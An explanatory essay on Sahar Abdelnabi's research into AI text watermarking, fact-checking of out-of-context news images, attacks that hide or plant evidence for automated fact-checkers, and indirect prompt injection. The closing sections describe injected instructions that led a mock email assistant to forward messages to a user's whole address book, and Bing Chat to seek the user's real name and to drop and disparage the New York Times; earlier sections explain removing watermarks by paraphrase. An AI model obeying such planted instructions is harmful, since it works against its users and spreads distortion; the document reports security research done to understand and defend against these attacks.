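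Watermarking during sampling also avoids AWT's typical mistakes. AWT replaces words in a finished sentence, so the surrounding words may no longer fit, as in "has were". When the watermark influences the choice of a word during sampling, the model writes the rest of the sentence to follow from it. This method also requires no extra networks to be trained, and the detector needs only a secret key.

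Abdelnabi and Fritz had considered marking text during generation. A 2017 system hid messages this way by restricting which words a model could use, but they rejected the idea because it constrained the model too much. Kirchenbauer and colleagues solved that problem by favouring some words without banning the others. Abdelnabi and Fritz also trained a small language model to write text that already contained the message, but its accuracy dropped once it had to continue from its own words. They kept to rewriting, which works with any model and sampling method.

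Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, published in *Nature* in 2024, interferes even less. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), this family of methods goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and changes only the source of randomness. If a model would write "overcast" 60% of the time and "grey" 40% of the time, it still does so over many sentences, but the secret key and the preceding words determine which one appears where. Anyone with the key can check whether the choices fit. When Google applied the watermark to part of Gemini's traffic, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly.

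### What European law now requires

In 2020 Abdelnabi and Fritz hoped to start a discussion about regulating watermarks. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a way that software can detect. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the rules took effect on 2 August 2026, two weeks after the European Commission issued guidelines on them. Models already on the market get a transition period. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from June 2026, explains how to comply. It is voluntary but has about 190 signatories.

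Anthropic is one of them and uses a version of SynthID-Text for its Claude models. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. Some critics argued that any influence on word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that the code sets a threshold of 200 tokens (about 150 words).

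Abdelnabi and Fritz's plan for news platforms has partly come true. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, media organisations, fact-checkers, regulators and researchers can apply to use the company's detector. But Claude's watermark contains no information about the customer, so it cannot be used to trace misuse to an account, which AWT's separate marks were meant to allow. Researchers are still working on watermarks that carry longer messages, for example in *QuantileMark* (2026).

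A match is also weaker evidence of authorship than it may seem. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press officer who has Claude translate or tidy up a human-written press release could end up with a watermarked document. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detectable, but a full translation carries it throughout.

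Images usually get two marks. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI adds signed metadata and a SynthID watermark in the pixels. Taking a screenshot is enough to remove the metadata.

### Models that anyone can download

AWT's defence depended on Abdelnabi and Fritz's assumptions that the most capable models might stay behind APIs, as GPT-3 had, and that training a substitute would cost an attacker too much. They cited training cost estimates of $1.6 million for a model the size of the largest GPT-2 and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

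The first assumption was partly right, since Anthropic and OpenAI still keep their best models on their own or their partners' servers, where they can watermark the output. But other companies publish the weights of very capable models, so an attacker no longer needs to train one. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but that makes little difference for generating a plausible fake news story.

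Sampling watermarks are easy to avoid on a downloaded model, because whoever runs the model controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out. They could skip a separate rewriting step like AWT just as easily. A watermark learned in training and carried in the weights, like the image fingerprint, would be harder to remove, but a developer would have to choose to include it.

An open model can also remove a watermark from someone else's text by paraphrasing it. In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues argued that this would lower the text's quality, assuming that public models were much weaker than the watermarked one. They added that an attacker with an equally strong model would have no reason to use the watermarked service. Both points were reasonable then, but attackers lose less quality as the gap between open and closed models narrows. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes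 that rephrasing with a model that adds no watermark can remove Claude's, though the many changes needed might make the text worse. Anthropic likewise warns that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can make the watermark undetectable.

Watermarks therefore work best on people who use a mainstream service and don't try to hide it. That probably includes many students, spammers and careless propagandists, so watermarks are worth having. But an article without one could come from a person, an open model or a paraphrasing tool, and a reader still has to check whether it is true. Abdelnabi and Fritz suggested adding other checks, including automated fact-checking, for articles with only a weak watermark match.

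## 2021 to 2023: checking news images, and misleading the fact-checker

A watermark can help show that a model produced a picture, but a lot of misinformation uses ordinary photographs. *SAFE-MR* (2026) gives the example of a genuine photograph of a flood with a false location and date. A deepfake detector looks for signs of generation or editing, and this photograph has none. Only the connection between an out-of-context image and its caption is false, so a checker has to find out where the photograph came from.

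Making such a pair takes no technical skill, and in 2021 Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach showed that software could do it in bulk. Their dataset, NewsCLIPpings, contains photographs and captions from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post. Half of the pairs are genuine. For the other half, a program matched a real caption with a photograph from another story that seemed to fit it. People who saw only the pairs were right 65.6% of the time and spotted 35% of the false ones.

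### Searching in both directions

Abdelnabi and colleagues tried to automate the search a careful reader would do to check a suspicious picture. Their main example is a falsely paired image and caption involving David Cameron, the former British prime minister.

The program first searches the web with the photograph. Google returns up to 20 pages that contain it, along with a list of names and topics associated with the picture. The program collects the page titles and the photograph's captions from these pages, and compares them with the caption it is checking. In the Cameron example, the names match but the locations differ.

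It then searches with the caption and collects up to 10 images, which it compares with the photograph. The images may not show the same event, but they show what kind of picture usually accompanies the story. For the Cameron pair, the search found similar pictures of Cameron with different details in the scene.

Finally, the program compares the photograph directly with its caption using CLIP, an OpenAI model that embeds images and text in the same space, so that a picture lies close to a sentence describing it. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained CLIP further on the NewsCLIPpings pairs.

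The Consistency-Checking Network combines all these comparisons. Much of what a search returns is irrelevant, so the network needs a way to concentrate on the useful items, and it does this with attention. Each evidence item j has two learned lists of numbers, m_j for matching and c_j for content. If q represents the caption or photograph under examination, the weight of each item is:

p_j = exp(q · m_j) / Σ exp(q · m_k), summed over all items k

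Here q · m_j is a score that is high when the item matches the query well. Suppose three captions from the web score 2, 1 and 0. Their weights are then 67%, 24% and 9%, so the first caption has the most influence on the result:

o = q + Σ p_j c_j, summed over all items j

The network does this separately for the images, the scenes they show, the captions and the list of names. It joins the four results to the output of CLIP, and a final classifier turns them into a probability that the pair is false. Nobody labelled the evidence as relevant or irrelevant, so the network learned the weights from the correct verdicts alone. In one pair that it correctly classified as false, it gave the most weight to place names that contradicted the caption.

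### What the web evidence added

| Version | Accuracy on NewsCLIPpings |
| --- | --- |
| CLIP alone, no web evidence | 66.1% |
| Simple average of similarity to the evidence | 70.6% |
| Early network, all evidence | 73.5% |
| Early network without images from the web | 62.5% |
| Early network without captions from the web | 57.4% |
| Improved network | 84.2% |
| Improved network, copies of the source article removed | 80.3% |
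| Final network, copies removed | 84.7% |

The final network was right almost 19 percentage points more often than CLIP alone. Removing either kind of evidence made an early version of the network less accurate, though the final version might have been less affected. The largest single improvement, nearly 11 points, came from rescaling each component's output before combining them.

The genuine pairs come from published articles, so a search can return the article itself. Abdelnabi and colleagues worried that a network could learn to label a pair genuine whenever that happened. They removed exact copies of the image or caption that came from the same website as the original. Accuracy fell by about 4 points, and later improvements made up the loss, so the network evidently does more than find the source article. However, the filter left copies on other websites, and news outlets often print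 the same agency photograph with the same caption, so some genuine pairs may still have been easy to identify.

They also tested a network given the evidence but not the photograph and caption. It scored 53.4%, close to guessing. Every caption in the dataset appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so a network can't succeed by learning what false captions look like.

In the first of two user studies, eight crowd workers judged 100 pairs after being shown the web evidence. They averaged 81% accuracy and the best worker reached 89%, while the network scored 80% on the same pairs. About 12% of the pairs were hard to verify, and the network also did poorly on these. Some were generic scenes with very specific captions, and for others the image search had found nothing useful.

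Two more groups of eight then judged another 100 pairs, with only four evidence items of each type. Workers who saw the items with the highest attention weights averaged 86%, compared with 78% for those who saw the items with the lowest. The weights can therefore help a fact-checker decide what to read first, though the groups were too small to measure the benefit precisely. The researchers had chosen these pairs from cases where the searches returned plenty of evidence, so the 86% does not show that people do better with less.

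Abdelnabi and colleagues wanted a person to make the final decision. False pairs are much rarer in real life than in the dataset, so an automatic checker would flag many genuine pairs, as with phishing pages. It might also rely on outdated evidence, miss subtle cases or give users a false sense of security. Someone could also misuse it by running false pairs through it and publishing only those that passed.

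### Newer systems and harder tests

Later systems use multimodal language models, which can explain their verdicts in words. *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2025) lets such a model plan its own investigation. The model can search the web with text or an image, or estimate where a photograph was taken. It writes up what it finds and searches again if the evidence is insufficient, for up to three rounds.

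Braun and colleagues tested DEFAME on a newer benchmark, VERITE, which includes real cases of misinformation and makes it harder to guess the answer from the image or text alone. DEFAME scored 83.9% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, but 67.1% with the smaller GPT-4o mini. The researchers also collected 300 claims from after GPT-4o's training data ended, 140 of them with images, so that the answers wouldn't be in that data. On these, DEFAME scored 69.7%. The VERITE result can't be compared with the 84.7% from 2021 because the tests are too different.

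Braun and colleagues include the 2021 method among systems that, in their view, often rely on superficial similarity and can't explain their decisions. *SAFE-MR* raises the related problem that a system may treat a report on the same topic as support, even though the report doesn't establish where or when a photograph was taken. This is a fair criticism of the Consistency-Checking Network, which can detect that two captions name different cities but has no step for determining that a photograph is older than the event in its caption.

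The way researchers build a benchmark can also make it too easy. *NepOOC-M* (2026), a study of Nepali and English news, found that the text alone was often enough to identify false pairs, largely because of how the benchmark was built. NewsCLIPpings avoids that shortcut by using each caption twice. But a program still chooses its false pairs, whereas a propagandist would choose a photograph to support a particular story.

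Another problem is that the web may already contain the answer. Braun and colleagues excluded major fact-checking websites and, where they knew a claim's date, anything published later. One method in *Fact-Checking at Scale* (Phan, Le-Duc and colleagues, 2025) instead starts by looking for a website that already calls the image-caption pair out of context. If it finds none, it can accept the pair as genuine because another website has a matching image or caption. This may be useful for checking an old rumour, but a new false pair could pass simply because other websites had copied it.

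Braun and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that about 80% of the claims professional fact-checkers examine combine text with other media. That figure does not separate real photographs with false captions from AI-generated pictures. A new AI-generated picture has no earlier appearance to find, so a method based on image search loses the captions that were its most valuable evidence in 2021. A watermark could help in that case.

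### Hiding and planting evidence

All these systems can go wrong if the pages they find are deceptive. In 2021, Abdelnabi and colleagues noted that websites might contradict each other because of politics or misinformation. They did not see this in their data, and wrote that studying it might require "poisoning the search results". Abdelnabi and Fritz later studied the problem in *Fact-Saboteurs*, using fact-checkers that read only text.

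They had real cases to draw on. Far-right groups had manipulated the Croatian Wikipedia for almost a decade, and someone had changed Wikipedia's description of a medical procedure from "controversial" to "well documented and studied".

The experiments used FEVER, a collection of about 185,000 claims that people had written from Wikipedia articles. An automated checker finds relevant pages, selects up to five sentences and decides whether they support the claim, refute it or give too little information. Abdelnabi and Fritz studied two kinds of evidence manipulation:

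- *Hiding*, which they call camouflaging, alters true evidence so that the checker no longer finds it or can no longer use it to settle the claim.
- *Planting* introduces false evidence that agrees with the claim the attacker wants people to believe.

One attack could hide evidence without saying anything false. A program paraphrased the relevant sentences and selected versions that left out the important fact. Most of the verdicts that changed became "not enough information". The table shows how often the checker was right when the altered sentences replaced the originals and when they appeared alongside them.

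| Attack | True claims | False claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% |
| Hiding, original replaced | 51.0% | 54.3% |
| Hiding, original still present | 88.8% | 71.0% |
| Planting, original replaced | not tested | 49.2% |
| Planting, original still present | not tested | 51.2% |

Hiding evidence worked only when the attacker could replace the original, which is difficult if it is on a newspaper's or government's website. Planting evidence worked almost as well with the true evidence still present. In a stronger version of the planting attack, one added sentence cut accuracy on false claims from 71% to 44%, and two cut it to 38%. The attackers did not need the checker's internal parameters, and most attacks were only slightly weaker when the attackers had just a tenth of the training data.

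Abdelnabi and Fritz credit Du and colleagues with an earlier planting attack that added whole AI-written articles, which was more effective against claims with no evidence either way. Abdelnabi and Fritz contributed the hiding attacks, less conspicuous forms of planting and a systematic account of what each attack requires.

It was much harder to make the checker reject a true claim. To test the claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food*, the researchers planted three sentences saying that Columbia Pictures had released it. The checker found them along with the true one but still labelled the claim supported, and its confidence fell only from 96% to 86%. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspected that the checker was searching for any sentence that agreed with the claim and ignoring those that disagreed. That would also explain why a single planted sentence could make it accept a false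 claim.

These results probably overstate the danger to professional fact-checking. Many FEVER claims depend on only one or two sentences from a single source, while journalists usually consult several sources. Abdelnabi and Fritz made no real edits to Wikipedia, so they could not tell how quickly its editors would notice such changes. They also did not test whether the attacks would mislead people using the checker.

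They proposed several defences, mostly borrowed from journalism, but did not test them. They suggested that a checker should use independent sources and consider how trustworthy each one is. The image checker already did this to a small extent by learning from the websites its evidence came from, which added 0.8 points to its accuracy. They also suggested that a checker should group the evidence for and against a claim and weigh them. It could read the text from an image of the page to avoid hidden characters that confuse software but not people.

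Another proposal was to fact-check the evidence itself. The three planted sentences about *Soul Food* named the same studio but gave release dates in 2004, 2009 and 2012. Checking the release date would have exposed the contradiction. More capable language models can keep such details consistent, so this defence is probably weaker now.

The published version of *Fact-Saboteurs* cites ChatGPT, so it was revised after the chatbot's launch. Some of its warnings about language models may therefore not be predictions from September 2022.

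### From false facts to hidden instructions

Five months after *Fact-Saboteurs* first appeared, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described indirect prompt injection. Abdelnabi was one of the two lead authors. The attacks in both papers start with an attacker who cannot change the model or the user's request but can put text where the system is likely to retrieve it.

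In *Fact-Saboteurs*, the fact-checking model uses the attacker's text as evidence, and the direct effect is a wrong or missing verdict. An indirect prompt injection instead gives the model an instruction, and a model that follows it may do anything its application allows. In one test, an email made a mock assistant send copies of the message to everyone in the user's address book. In another, hidden text made Microsoft's Bing Chat try to find out the user's real name.

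Instructions also make it easier to hide evidence. Greshake and colleagues injected a prompt telling Bing Chat not to give answers from the *New York Times*. The newspaper's pages did not change, but the chatbot left it out of its summary of the news. When the researchers asked about the *Times*, the chatbot replied that it had lost its credibility and searched for material to support this. The hiding attacks in *Fact-Saboteurs* had failed unless the attacker replaced the original, whereas here the attacker only had to add text elsewhere.

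Abdelnabi and Fritz measured their attack on thousands of claims. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated theirs but gave no success rates, and they tested Bing Chat with pages on their own computers to avoid affecting other users. But their attacks took far less skill. They wrote the prompts in ordinary language, and many worked on the first attempt.

Defences against one attack may not stop the other. Consulting several sources helps against a planted false statement, but an attacker can inject an instruction to ignore the other sources. A filter that removes instructions would still let the false statement through. Greshake and colleagues also warned that people could flood the internet with disinformation to dominate chatbots' summaries.

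They did not cite *Fact-Saboteurs*, but Abdelnabi later connected the two lines of work. In her thesis, she describes the poisoning of AI search results as "a threat similar to what we have envisioned" in the earlier paper. In her research statement, she reports seeing attacks at Microsoft in which AI assistants prioritized untrusted emails from outside a company over its internal documents. She calls this "a very similar threat model" to evidence manipulation.

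Those remarks are mainly about untrustworthy information, though, and neither says that *Fact-Saboteurs* led to the work on hidden instructions. That would be an interpretation, and the thesis gives some reason to doubt it, because it credits Greshake, Shailesh Mishra and Christoph Endres with the idea of placing prompts in external data. Abdelnabi refined the idea into "indirect prompt injection", worked out the final threat model and designed the attacks on Bing Chat. Her earlier work on manipulated evidence may have helped with that, since the Bing Chat tests include hiding a source and spreading a false claim.
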